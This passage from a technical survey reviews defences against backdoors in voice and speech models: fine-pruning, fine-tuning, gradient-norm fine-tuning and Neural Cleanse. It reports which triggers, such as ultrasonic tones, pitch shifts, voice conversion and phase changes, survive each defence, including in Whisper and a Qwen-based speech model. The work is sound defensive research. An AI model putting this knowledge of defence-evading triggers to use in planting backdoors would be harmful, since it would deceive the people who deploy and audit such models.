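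Fine-pruning's poor results do not seem to come from the way audio triggers spread through a recording. Audio BadNets puts a white block at a fixed position in the grid of MFCC features, which makes it the closest of the seven attacks to a patch on an image. After fine-pruning, it still worked 82.06% of the time on LSTM and 25.20% on ResNet, where clean accuracy had dropped to 44.64%. Fine-pruning did best on KWT against PBSM, which raises the pitch and adds a short high sound, and VSVC, which converts the voice, although both alter the whole recording. In these two cases, attack success fell by about 76 points and clean accuracy by about 20, so pruning must have affected the backdoor more than the normal task.

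Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with 30 commands on ResNet and LSTM. Average attack success fell to 43.60% on ResNet, with clean accuracy at 47.60%, and to 73.99% on LSTM, with clean accuracy at 73.11%. ResNet kept more of both its accuracy and the backdoor than it had with ten commands. Over-pruning explains the EAT figures and probably much of the ResNet figures, and the architecture may explain much of the LSTM result. We can therefore confidently attribute little in these experiments to the input being sound.

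### When the backdoor and the recogniser fail together

A single before-and-after figure depends on how many neurons the researchers pruned. Several studies instead pruned progressively more neurons and reported attack success and clean accuracy at each stage, so readers can see how often the attack still succeeded when clean accuracy began to fall.

Cai and colleagues saw the two measures fall almost equally in ResNet-18 models with PBSM and VSVC backdoors. They attribute this to the triggers, which are complex and affect the whole recording, and argue that the backdoor therefore does not occupy separate neurons. The explanation is plausible but untested, because their pruning experiment had no simple additive trigger for comparison.

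Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern in speaker identification when they pruned ECAPA-TDNN models containing their phase-based backdoor, GDBACK. On both LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1, attack success fell only a little while clean accuracy stayed near its original level. Stronger pruning weakened the backdoor further but also made the models noticeably worse at identifying speakers.

*DRL-CLBA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested pruning on spoken digits, the task used in the 2018 test. Its attack hides a sound in each recording, in a way that varies between recordings, and keeps the correct labels on the poisoned training data. Before pruning, the attack succeeded 91.10% of the time on one network, ERes2Net, and 93.15% on EAT-S, a version of EAT. As Huang and colleagues pruned more of either network, attack success and clean accuracy both fell, and at high pruning rates the two curves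 were nearly identical. Pruning had affected the fixed-noise attack of 2018 quite differently on the same kind of task, so the difficulty does not come from spoken digits as such.

Pruning gave more varied results against backdoors triggered by an emotional tone of voice. In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues pruned ResNet and ECAPA-TDNN models trained to identify ten English or ten Chinese speakers. In early trials, pruning only the last convolutional layer had little effect on some of the backdoors, so they varied both the share of neurons removed from each layer and the number of layers pruned, working backwards from the last.

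Attack success and clean accuracy usually fell together here too. In four of the combinations of network, language and emotion, the backdoor still worked after the model could no longer recognise people. For ResNet with neutral English speech as the trigger, attack success hardly fell. Attack success sometimes rose when the researchers pruned only a few layers. They suggest that removing neurons used for normal identification gave the trigger's neurons more influence over the output, but they did not measure this.

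Pruning did work in one of their experiments, where the trigger was English speech in a surprised tone and the network was ECAPA-TDNN. Removing a small share of the neurons from half of the convolutional layers cut attack success by 41.4% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Some of the neurons behind that backdoor must have been much less important for ordinary speech. Surprise is as much a part of natural speech as sadness, so a natural trigger doesn't have to share all its neurons with the normal task. The result also suggests that pruning only the last layer may miss backdoors that a wider search would find. A defender who doesn't have the trigger would struggle to choose this pruning setting, though, because it would look no better than any other that preserves clean accuracy.

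The curves fall together, as you would expect if the backdoor and the normal task share neurons. Liu and colleagues got the same kind of curve from a speech model in which they had forced this sharing so that the backdoor would survive pruning. Cai, Xiong and the *EmoBack* researchers only poisoned training data, so if the backdoor and the normal task share neurons in their models, the sharing arose from ordinary training.

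A neuron that clean speech also uses can carry the trigger through the strength of its response. Suppose a pitch-sensitive neuron has an average output of 0.8 on ordinary speech and 2.4 on speech with raised pitch. The later layers could learn that an output above 2 means "up". Because ordinary speech also activates the neuron, it would rank well above the dormant ones by average output. Liu and colleagues noted this possibility, and also that a trigger might work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate.

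The curves could also mean that the backdoor has its own neurons, but that these are about as active on clean speech as the useful ones. Pruning would then remove both kinds in no particular order. Schoof and colleagues suggest something like this for sad and neutral speech, where they suspect that activity is spread more evenly across the network.

Zhou and colleagues came closer to settling the matter by testing neurons one at a time. They switched off a neuron and recorded two changes:

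- **Clean loss change** = the model's error on clean speech with the neuron off − its error with the neuron on.
- **Backdoor loss change** = the same difference on triggered speech, counting any answer other than the attacker's target as an error.

If both changes are positive, the neuron helps with both tasks. Zhou and colleagues found such "hybrid" neurons, and others that helped only the backdoor, in the last two convolutional layers of a model with the Audio BadNets backdoor. Researchers can run this test because they have the trigger, which a defender does not.

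They also measured gradients, which show how strongly training would change each neuron, on 50 clean recordings. For both Audio BadNets and JingleBack, the attack based on guitar effects, neurons that helped the backdoor mostly had larger gradients than those that helped only with clean speech. A neuron that is dormant on clean speech has a gradient of zero, so these backdoor neurons, including many that served only the backdoor, were active on clean recordings. This is the most direct evidence against the dormant-neuron assumption in a voice model, though it comes from one network and two triggers. The finding also led Zhou and colleagues to develop a repair method, gradient-norm fine-tuning.

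These results do not rule out fine-pruning as a whole, because Cai, Xiong, Huang, Schoof and their respective colleagues all reported pruning without the fine-tuning that should follow it. Schoof and colleagues omitted it to save time and computation. In 2018, pruning alone failed against shared neurons, while fine-pruning removed the backdoor completely. The later studies show that pruning does not separate the backdoor from the recogniser, but not how much of the backdoor fine-tuning would have removed.

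Not every experiment described as pruning tests the dormant-neuron assumption. *Bloodroot* (2025) describes a test on spoken commands that ranks channels by the size of their weights and removes the smallest. A channel's weights can be small even if it is active on clean speech, or large even if it is dormant, so the test's result gives little information about a defence that ranks neurons by their activity.

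### Cleaning the speech before pruning

If pruning cannot separate the backdoor from the recogniser, a defender can also try to remove the trigger from the sound. Sun, Zhong and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *Towards Robust Speech Models*. They first pass each recording through a network that splits it into speech and noise, and keep the speech. They then use the cleaned recordings to rank and prune the recogniser's neurons, and fine-tune what is left.

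The paper describes its task as speech recognition, but the model in its experiments identifies ten speakers of Mandarin from three-second clips. The model is a small convolutional network, tested on 400 recordings. One trigger was the sound of an aeroplane mixed into the speech, and the other two were PBSM and VSVC. The table shows attack success for the full method and for each of its two halves alone, with 1% of the data poisoned.

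| Defence | Aeroplane sound | PBSM | VSVC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.71% | 88.29% | 88.29% |
| Fine-pruning alone | 38.14% | 79.43% | 80.86% |
| Speech enhancement without pruning | 11.71% | 24.86% | 34.86% |
| Both | 1.43% | 22.57% | 26.86% |

In the row for fine-pruning alone, clean accuracy stayed above 92% for all three triggers, so over-pruning can't explain the results. On the same network and task, fine-pruning removed more than half of the attack's success with the additive trigger but only about 10% of it with PBSM and 8% with VSVC. These results are better evidence than Zhou and colleagues' that transformation triggers are harder to prune. The comparison may still put fine-pruning at a disadvantage, because Sun and colleagues assume that many of the defender's recordings contain triggers, and without enhancement the defender might have to prune and fine-tune on those.

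Enhancement accounts for most of the combined method's reduction in attack success. Without pruning, it lowered attack success by 78 percentage points for the aeroplane sound, 63 for PBSM and 53 for VSVC. Adding pruning lowered it by a further 10, 2 and 8 points. When Sun and colleagues removed 60% of the neurons instead of 20%, attack success changed by less than two points for every trigger. The enhancement-only results may include some retraining, however, because clean accuracy on the VSVC model rose from 94.86% to 100%, which would be surprising if they had changed only the recordings.

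It makes sense that a network trained to separate speech from noise would remove the sound of an aeroplane. The full method also kept attack success at or below 2.14% when the trigger was birdsong, a train or a buzzer. The reason enhancement helped against VSVC is less clear, because VSVC adds no separate sound. The enhancement network may have removed small traces left by the voice conversion. Ye and colleagues had found that such traces were the real trigger in a similar attack.

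Sun and colleagues state in their abstract that the method reduces the success rate of attacks such as PBSM and VSVC to below 1.5%. Their results support this figure for the aeroplane sound but not for PBSM or VSVC. When they poisoned 5% of the data instead of 1%, VSVC succeeded 54.29% of the time despite the full defence, and at 10% the rate was 58.86%.

Even when the defence stopped the attack, the model didn't always identify the right speaker. After the full defence, it named the true speaker in 92.57% of recordings with the aeroplane sound, but in only 17.14% with PBSM and 12.29% with VSVC. Guessing among the ten speakers would be right about 10% of the time. The VSVC result is unsurprising, because voice conversion replaces the features that identify the speaker, and repairing the model can't restore them.

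The method as described stops pruning when attack success on the enhanced recordings falls below a threshold, but Sun and colleagues also assume that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target. Such a defender cannot calculate attack success and would have to go back to watching clean accuracy.

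## Fine-tuning on clean speech

To fine-tune a suspect model, a defender continues training the whole network on trusted recordings, in the hope that the backdoor fades. This doesn't require finding the backdoor's neurons. Fine-tuning has removed some backdoors from voice models almost completely and left others at full strength. A variant that penalises large gradients has worked much better on command recognisers, though the evidence for it on sound comes from a single paper.

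### Why a model should forget its backdoor, and why it may not

Neural networks that train on new examples tend to lose abilities those examples don't require. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and Cai and colleagues give it as the reason for fine-tuning a backdoored model. In the running example, the recogniser learned to connect the tone with "up" because doing so reduced its errors on the poisoned recordings. The connection doesn't reduce errors on clean recordings, so training should gradually disturb it while adjusting the weights to suit clean speech, and nothing in the new data would restore it.

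Each training step changes a weight *w* by a simple rule:

new *w* = *w* − learning rate × gradient

The gradient for a weight *w* is the rate at which the error on the current recordings would rise if *w* increased slightly. Fine-tuning on clean recordings can therefore change only weights that affect the model's output on clean speech. A dormant neuron's weights have zero gradients, so they stay the same. In 2018, Liu and colleagues used this to explain why fine-tuning alone had a limited effect.

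A backdoor may also survive in neurons that clean speech does activate. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights to reduce the error on clean speech, and it can do this without changing the model's response to the tone, because no clean recording contains the tone. The backdoor disappears only if these changes happen to damage it. Whether they do depends on the trigger, the learning rate, the length of training and the amount of clean data.

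### Plain fine-tuning on voice models

In most published tests on voice models, plain fine-tuning left much of the backdoor in place. The table gives the amount of clean data as a share of the clean training set.

| Source | Trigger | Model and task | Clean data | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Audio BadNets | ResNet, commands | 5% | 99.27% | 99.38% |
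| Zhou and colleagues | Ultrasonic tone | ResNet, commands | 5% | 100% | 100% |
| Zhou and colleagues | JingleBack | ResNet, commands | 5% | 97.42% | 72.19% |
| Cai and colleagues | PBSM | ResNet-18, commands | 10% | 95.78% | Above 45% |
| Cai and colleagues | VSVC | ResNet-18, commands | 10% | 97.57% | Above 45% |
| Huang and colleagues | DRL-CLBA | ERes2Net, digits | Not stated | 91.10% | About 60% |
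| Huang and colleagues | DRL-CLBA | EAT-S, digits | Not stated | 93.15% | Above 65% |
| Ye and colleagues | Voice conversion | VGG19, commands | Not stated | 99.04% | About half |
| Ye and colleagues | Voice conversion | RawNet3, speakers | Not stated | 99.94% | Little changed |
| Xiong and colleagues | GDBACK | ECAPA-TDNN, speakers (LibriSpeech) | 5% | 99.70% | Slightly lower |
| Xiong and colleagues | GDBACK | ECAPA-TDNN, speakers (VoxCeleb1) | 5% | 94.66% | Little changed |

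Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor in some of these models, but slowly. In tests by Cai and colleagues, attack success fell as fine-tuning continued at half the original learning rate. Huang and colleagues saw a similar decline over 40 epochs, or passes through the data, while clean accuracy stayed above 92%. A defender could have continued fine-tuning or raised the learning rate without an obvious drawback, but neither paper shows how much of the backdoor would then have remained.

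Too little training is a less likely explanation for GDBACK's resistance to fine-tuning. Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned for 50 epochs, more than the 30 they used to train the models. On VoxCeleb1, the model started with a clean accuracy of only 74.24% and gradually got better at identifying speakers, so fine-tuning was clearly affecting it. Attack success still barely changed, so the model could improve on clean speech without losing its response to the phase trigger.

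Both speaker-identification studies found fine-tuning almost useless, while results were mixed for command and digit recognisers. Ye and colleagues suggest that a speaker model merges the converted voice with the target person's identity more thoroughly than a command model could. But their two models also differ in architecture and training data, so the task may not explain the difference.

Of the three triggers that Zhou and colleagues tested on one network, the fixed block and the fixed tone survived completely, while the guitar effects, which transform the whole recording, lost about 25 points. The pruning results would suggest a different order. Perhaps clean speech uses more of the features that detect the guitar effects, so clean training disturbs them more. GDBACK also transforms the whole recording but survived, so fine-tuning doesn't weaken all triggers of this kind.

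Plain fine-tuning can also work very well on audio. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it in *BackdoorMBTI*, a collection of backdoor tests for images, text and sound. They fine-tuned a small convolutional network that recognises 35 spoken words. The attacks included Blend, which uses a fixed sound as its trigger, and DABA, which uses everyday background sounds.

| Trigger | Attack success before and after | Clean accuracy before and after | Triggered words recognised correctly afterwards |
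|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 95.64% → 0.26% | 89.64% → 91.02% | 84.58% |
| Ultrasonic tone | 91.96% → 0.32% | 87.71% → 89.32% | 57.70% |
| JingleBack | 93.61% → 1.56% | 89.67% → 90.63% | 16.88% |
| DABA | 91.85% → 31.44% | 88.58% → 90.70% | 7.72% |

The last column shows that a repaired recogniser may still fail on triggered speech. Guitar effects no longer let the attacker choose the output, but the recogniser got only about one word in six right. The effects also lead to errors in models without a backdoor, so the repair may not be the cause.

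After fine-tuning, the ultrasonic tone had a success rate of 100% in the tests by Zhou and colleagues and 0.32% in those by Yu and colleagues. Both studies used the same kind of trigger on audio, so neither of those factors can explain the difference, but their networks, word lists and training settings differed. Clean accuracy rose by one to two points in every row of the table above, but fell by one to two points when Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned. This could mean that Yu and colleagues trained on more clean data, or that their original models had not finished learning.

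Results on images vary just as much. *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of fine-tuning against eight attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Fine-tuning on 5% of the training data cut attack success from 95.03% to 1.48% when the trigger was a patch, but only from 99.92% to 96.11% when it was a faint picture blended over the whole photograph. Average attack success after fine-tuning was 34.75% across the eight attacks.

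Training settings alone may account for large differences in how well fine-tuning works. Input-aware, one of the eight attacks, generates a different trigger for each picture. Lin and colleagues reduced its success rate to 1.72% by fine-tuning, but *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports that fine-tuning left it at 65.85% with the same dataset, network architecture and share of clean data. So when a paper shows that a voice backdoor survives fine-tuning, different settings might have removed it.

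The outcome also differs between large pre-trained models. Krčo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean speech removed their speaker-activated backdoor from Whisper but only weakened it in a speech model based on Qwen2.5-3B.

### Penalising large gradients

Zhou and colleagues developed gradient-norm fine-tuning (GN-FT) after finding that neurons involved in the backdoor tended to have large gradients on clean speech. The method trains on clean recordings as before, but with an extra term in the quantity that training tries to minimise:

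loss = *L* + λ‖∇*L*‖

Here *L* is the ordinary error on clean recordings, and ∇*L* is its gradient, a vector with one entry for each weight. ‖∇*L*‖ is the length of that vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training with this loss favours weights that can change slightly without much effect on the error. Zhou and colleagues expected the penalty to act mainly on the backdoor neurons and leave most clean neurons alone.

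Minimising this loss directly would be expensive, because training would need to know how each gradient changes when each weight changes. A table of these values, called the Hessian, has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. GN-FT avoids it with an approximation from general deep-learning research:

1. Write θ for all the weights, *g*₁ for ∇*L*(θ) and *u* for *g*₁/‖*g*₁‖, the direction in which the error rises fastest.
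2. The gradient of the penalty is λ*Hu*, where *H* is the Hessian.
3. By a first-order Taylor expansion, moving the weights a short distance *r* along *u* changes the gradient by about *rHu*. If *g*₂ is the gradient at θ + *ru*, then *Hu* ≈ (*g*₂ − *g*₁)/*r*.
4. The gradient of the whole loss is therefore about *g*₁ + (λ/*r*)(*g*₂ − *g*₁). With α = λ/*r*, this equals (1 − α)*g*₁ + α*g*₂.

For each batch of clean recordings, the program computes *g*₁, moves the weights of a copy of the model slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and computes *g*₂ for that copy on the same recordings. It then updates the original model with the weighted mixture of the two gradients. This takes about twice as much computation as plain fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues set *r* to 0.05 and α to 0.7, so λ is 0.035.

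Suppose two weights both have a gradient of 0.10, so plain fine-tuning would change them equally. After the uphill move, the first weight's gradient is still 0.10, but the second's has risen to 0.30. The mixture is 0.10 for the first weight and 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.24 for the second, so GN-FT changes the second weight 2.4 times as much.

GN-FT can't easily repair a backdoor neuron that is completely dormant on clean speech. The neuron's gradient in *g*₁ is zero, so the uphill move doesn't change its weights. Its gradient in *g*₂ is then also zero, unless changes in earlier layers activate it.

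### What GN-FT achieved on command recognisers

Zhou and colleagues tested GN-FT with 5% of the clean training data on the same backdoored models they had used for fine-pruning. The table gives averages for ten commands.

| Network | Attack success before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 91.72% → 9.73% | 94.54% → 90.40% |
| LSTM | 94.85% → 10.85% | 94.78% → 87.11% |
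| Small CNN | 99.62% → 32.17% | 90.58% → 80.55% |
| KWT | 96.02% → 16.60% | 91.32% → 84.26% |
| EAT | 99.54% → 2.86% | 95.48% → 95.14% |

These recognisers are still usable, but most are only partly repaired. EAT lost almost none of its clean accuracy. The small CNN lost ten points, and JingleBack still worked on it 48.32% of the time. The ResNet average probably overstates the loss of clean accuracy, because the ResNet with the DABA backdoor started at an oddly high 99.91%, compared with about 93% for the other four. Without that model, the average loss is 2.5 points instead of 4.1.

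The comparison with plain fine-tuning is the best evidence for the penalty, because the network, the triggers and the amount of clean data were the same. GN-FT reduced the attack success rate to 2.92% for Audio BadNets, about 0.2% for the ultrasonic tone and 15.99% for JingleBack. Clean accuracy was 0.3 to 2.2 points lower than with plain fine-tuning. But some of the benefit could come from larger training steps, because the mixed gradient may be larger than the ordinary one and Zhou and colleagues don't report plain fine-tuning at a higher learning rate.

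With 30 commands, average attack success fell from 88.02% to 15.39% on ResNet and from 89.31% to 3.20% on LSTM. One pair of these results, for the ultrasonic tone, looks like a copying error. The paper gives the same figures for both networks after GN-FT, 0.12% attack success and 90.02% clean accuracy, although LSTM's clean accuracy was below 85% with every other trigger.

GN-FT did not reduce FlowMur's attack success on the 30-command ResNet, which was 41.31% before fine-tuning and 42.40% after. Clean accuracy barely changed either. On the LSTM, FlowMur's attack success fell from 46.93% to 2.72%. The sound that FlowMur generates may partly resemble "up" to a recogniser. If so, even a recogniser trained without poisoned recordings would sometimes output "up", and removing the backdoor would not stop that. Playing the trigger to a clean ResNet would test this explanation, but Zhou and colleagues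 report no such test. They name FlowMur and DABA as targets for future work.

The amount of clean data affected clean accuracy more than it affected attack success. Each cell gives attack success and then clean accuracy on the ten-command ResNet.

| Trigger | 2% clean data | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio BadNets | 10.00% / 85.20% | 2.92% / 91.06% | 3.54% / 93.46% | 3.31% / 95.17% | 2.88% / 95.89% |
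| Ultrasonic tone | 5.86% / 85.15% | 0.21% / 90.50% | 1.04% / 92.87% | 2.47% / 94.70% | 0.76% / 95.64% |
| JingleBack | 11.66% / 85.51% | 15.99% / 89.98% | 5.26% / 92.87% | 3.64% / 94.75% | 2.66% / 95.64% |

The ten-word training set in the ultrasonic-tone study contained roughly 13,600 recordings, so 2% of a set that size would be about 270 recordings, or 27 per word. GN-FT therefore removes most of these three backdoors with speech that a defender could collect in an afternoon, but it lowers clean accuracy by about seven or eight points. Attack success with JingleBack was higher at 5% than at 2%, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

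With 20% and 40% of the data, the repaired model was more accurate than the original. A defender with that much trusted speech could also consider discarding the suspect model and training a new one. Zhou and colleagues don't compare GN-FT with that option, or with plain fine-tuning on more than 5% of the data.

### How a quiet neuron can have a large gradient

The neuron measurements behind GN-FT seem to contradict the standard explanation for why fine-tuning fails, which is that backdoor neurons are dormant on clean speech. Dormant neurons should have zero gradients, yet Zhou and colleagues found that the gradients of backdoor neurons were mostly larger than those of clean neurons. They sorted neurons into four types by switching them off one at a time.

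| | Switching it off weakens the backdoor | Switching it off does not weaken the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| **Switching it off increases errors on clean speech** | Hybrid neuron | Clean neuron |
| **Switching it off does not increase errors on clean speech** | Backdoor neuron | Redundant neuron |

GN-FT penalises the gradient of the whole network and relies on the backdoor and hybrid neurons having the largest share of that gradient. It does not sort the neurons by type, because sorting requires the trigger.

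A quiet neuron can have a large gradient, though a completely dormant one can't, because the gradient depends on how strongly the neuron's output affects the answer as well as on how active the neuron is. The invented figures below are for two neurons that feed directly into the score for "up". The error signal is the gradient of the error with respect to that score.

| | Ordinary neuron | Backdoor neuron |
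|---|---|---|
| Average output on clean speech | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Weight connecting it to "up" | 0.5 | 5 |
| Error signal at "up" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Signal that reaches the neuron (weight × error signal) | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The gradients of a neuron's incoming weights are proportional to the signal in the last row. The backdoor neuron is almost silent on clean speech, but its incoming weights have gradients ten times as large, assuming similar inputs. Pruning by average activity would remove it early, and fine-tuning could still change it. Both accounts can therefore be true if "dormant" means nearly inactive, but not if it means an output of exactly zero. Zhou and colleagues don't report how active their backdoor neurons were on clean speech, so it is unclear whether this happened in their experiments.

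Image experiments by Lin and colleagues give some support to the idea that clean data affects backdoor neurons. They trained backdoored models to make more errors on clean images and, separately, on triggered ones. The neurons whose weights changed most in one case tended to change most in the other. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) offers the explanation that changing the backdoor neurons is an effective way to make the model misclassify clean inputs. Fine-tuning starts from the same gradients but moves the weights in the opposite direction.

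If the backdoor neurons have large gradients, dormancy can't explain why plain fine-tuning left Audio BadNets at 99.38% in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. A large gradient means training will change a neuron, but the change may not remove its response to the trigger. In the example above, fine-tuning could lower the backdoor neuron's bias until its output on clean speech fell from 0.1 to zero. The tone could still activate the neuron strongly, and clean speech would no longer change its weights. Fine-tuning might therefore make a quiet backdoor neuron dormant, though Zhou and colleagues measured the gradients only before repair.

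The reason GN-FT avoids the same outcome is less clear, since a dormant neuron would also keep the gradient penalty low. The penalty may instead shrink the large connecting weight, which would also weaken the response to the tone. Zhou and colleagues found fewer backdoor and hybrid neurons and more redundant ones after GN-FT. This confirms that the backdoor was largely gone from that model, but any successful repair might produce a similar change.

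### Related image defences and the missing audio tests

GN-FT contains nothing specific to sound, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as the first effective defence designed specifically for audio backdoors. Its penalty comes from earlier work on making neural networks generalise better, and Lin and colleagues had already used it against image backdoors in May 2024, with the same two-gradient update and the same values of *r* and α. Weilin Lin and Li Liu co-wrote both papers, but the audio paper doesn't cite the image one. The audio paper's contribution is the test on voice models and the measurements of their neurons.

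The image version has an additional first stage, in which Lin and colleagues train a copy of the model to fail on clean pictures, find the weights that change most and set the corresponding weights in the original model to zero. They then fine-tune with the gradient penalty. Average attack success on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.18%, with clean accuracy at 91.70%. Since the first stage needs only clean data, a defender could try it on a command recogniser, where it might help with triggers that GN-FT leaves partly active.

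FT-SAM, introduced in the 2023 paper on sharpness-aware minimisation, is closely related to GN-FT. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for weights where the error stays low after a small move in the worst direction. Its standard form updates the model using only the gradient computed after that move. This is the GN-FT update with α = 1, so GN-FT with α = 0.7 lies between plain fine-tuning and sharpness-aware training. In the Input-aware test where plain fine-tuning left attack success at 65.85%, FT-SAM reduced it to 1.07% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On a harder image task, plain fine-tuning had already reduced the same attack's success to 0.68%, and FT-SAM lost about five points of clean accuracy for no gain.

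There appears to be no published test on a voice model of FT-SAM or of two other well-known image defences, neural attention distillation and adversarial unlearning. Xiong and colleagues cite all three but do not test them, and none is among the seven defences that Yu and colleagues implemented. It is therefore unknown whether GN-FT is better for sound than the image methods it resembles. A comparison with FT-SAM would be especially useful and would need little more than changing α.

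Attention distillation seems less promising for the backdoors that plain fine-tuning leaves intact. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean data and uses it as a teacher. The defender then trains the original model to match the teacher's attention maps, which summarise how strongly each part of the input activates a layer. *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) shows that, after a successful repair, these maps show almost no activation in the corner of the picture that contains the trigger. On a spectrogram, the map would cover time and frequency, so the method should work better against a short tone than against a change of pitch throughout the recording.

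The teacher may also still have the backdoor. A teacher like the ResNet that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned would respond to the ultrasonic tone every time. In the image tests by Lin and colleagues, distillation usually did about as well as the fine-tuning it started from. The blended trigger's success rate was 97.69% after distillation, compared with 96.11% after fine-tuning, though distillation lowered the rate for one other stubborn attack from 78.44% to 47.83%. *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (2022) states that a small supply of clean data strongly limits distillation.

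The method builds its attention maps from the channels of a convolutional network, so transformers would need a modified version. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) adapts the method to the image encoder of a model that handles pictures and text. Attack success fell only from 92.00% to 89.33%, while performance on clean questions fell by more than three points.

Adversarial unlearning replaces the unknown trigger with a substitute. At each step, the program searches for a small change to the clean inputs that causes as many errors as possible, then trains the model to give the right answers despite that change. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 to 17.44% and lowered clean accuracy by about 3.5 points. It failed against every attack on a dataset with 200 classes, and Lin and colleagues attribute the failure to the number of classes. That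 would be a concern for speaker identification, where each speaker is a class and Xiong and colleagues used 251. The method also depends on the substitute resembling the real trigger. A small added sound could resemble a faint tone, but it would be a poor substitute for raised pitch or a converted voice.

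## Reconstructing the trigger from the model

Trigger inversion tries to recover the trigger itself, rather than the substitute used in adversarial unlearning. If the search succeeds, the defender learns that the model has a backdoor and which output the trigger produces, and can then train the model to ignore the trigger. Neural Cleanse, the best-known inversion method, works well on small patches in images. It also did well in one set of experiments on spoken commands, but missed a phase-based backdoor in speaker identification.

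### How Neural Cleanse works

Wang and colleagues, who devised Neural Cleanse, describe a backdoor as a shortcut between classes. In the running example, a faint tone turns every other command into "up". No such shortcut leads to "down", so a change that turned every recording into "down" would have to be much larger. The defender doesn't know the target, so for each of the ten words they look for the smallest change that turns every recording into that word.

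Each search adjusts a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 at every point of the input. Together they change a clean input *x* into

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × Δ

Where the mask is 0, the input stays as it was. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the input completely, and values in between mix the two. The program then minimises this quantity over a set of clean inputs:

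error in reaching the chosen class + λ × |*m*|

Here |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values, which serves as the trigger's size. The program adjusts λ during the search to keep the mask small while the model still assigns more than 99% of the clean inputs to the chosen class.

The defender now has one mask size per class and needs to decide whether any of them is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse does this in three steps:

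1. Find the median mask size.
2. Calculate how far each size is from that median, and take the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation.
3. Divide each class's distance by 1.4826 × the median absolute deviation. The result is the anomaly index.

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. A class is suspicious if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median size.

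Suppose the searches on the command recogniser give mask sizes of 52, 48, 50, 55, 47, 51, 49, 53 and 46 for nine of the words. The table shows the results for two possible sizes for "up".

| Mask size for "up" | Median size | Median absolute deviation | Distance of "up" from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 29.5 | 29.5 ÷ 3.71 = 8.0 |
| 44 | 49.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 ÷ 3.71 = 1.5 |

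In the second row, "up" still has the smallest mask of the ten, but Neural Cleanse misses the backdoor because it would flag "up" only if the word's mask were smaller than about 42. That threshold depends on the mask sizes of the other words. If those varied more, Neural Cleanse might miss even a mask of 20.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored image classifiers whose triggers covered about 1% to 7% of the picture. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models were all below 2.

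### Unlearning the recovered trigger

To repair a model, Wang and colleagues took 10% of its training data, added the recovered trigger to a fifth of those images and kept the correct labels. They then trained the model on this data for one epoch. For the smaller of their two face collections, they used all the training data because there was so little. The last column shows the results of the same training with clean images alone.

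| Model | Attack success before | After unlearning the recovered trigger | After training on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.90% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| Road signs | 97.40% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 97.20% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| Faces, 65 people | 97.03% | 6.09% | 93.30% |

Fine-tuning on clean data hardly affected these backdoors, but a short round of training with the recovered trigger almost removed them. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. Plain fine-tuning has often failed on voice models, so this result is a strong reason to want inversion to work on them.

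A recovered trigger would also help a defender choose which neurons to prune. The defender could compare each neuron's activity with and without the trigger, instead of assuming that the backdoor's neurons are inactive on clean speech. In the road-sign model, pruning 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer this way reduced attack success to almost zero and lowered clean accuracy by about five points.

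The recovered trigger can differ from the real one. In one of the face models, the search found a pattern less than a tenth the size of the attacker's, in another part of the picture. After Wang and colleagues pruned that model, the recovered pattern worked 10.1% of the time, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender with only the recovered pattern would have thought the repair was nearly complete. Unlearning reduced the original trigger's success rate on the same model to 3.70%.

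### Failures that have nothing to do with sound

Neural Cleanse misses some backdoors in image models too, so a failure on a voice model may have little to do with audio. It seems unreliable on deep networks even when the trigger is a plain patch. In *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) tested four large networks on two image collections, with a patch that covered 3.5% of the picture. Neural Cleanse distinguished the backdoored model from the clean one in one of the eight combinations. In two it flagged both models, and in five it flagged neither. They suggest that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct.

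Large triggers can also escape detection. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the patch on road signs beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture, the target label's mask was no longer unusually small. They considered this a limited threat because people would notice a large patch. That reasoning doesn't apply to the ultrasonic tone, which, as Koffas and colleagues point out, can last as long as the attacker likes without anyone hearing it.

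An attacker can also make each target less of an outlier by planting several backdoors. Neural Cleanse had difficulty once more than 8 of the 43 road signs were targets, because many small masks lower the median mask size and increase the spread. The individual searches still recovered the triggers, so a cautious defender could unlearn all of them without relying on the index. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* describes such an attack on voices, with a separate trigger for each target speaker.

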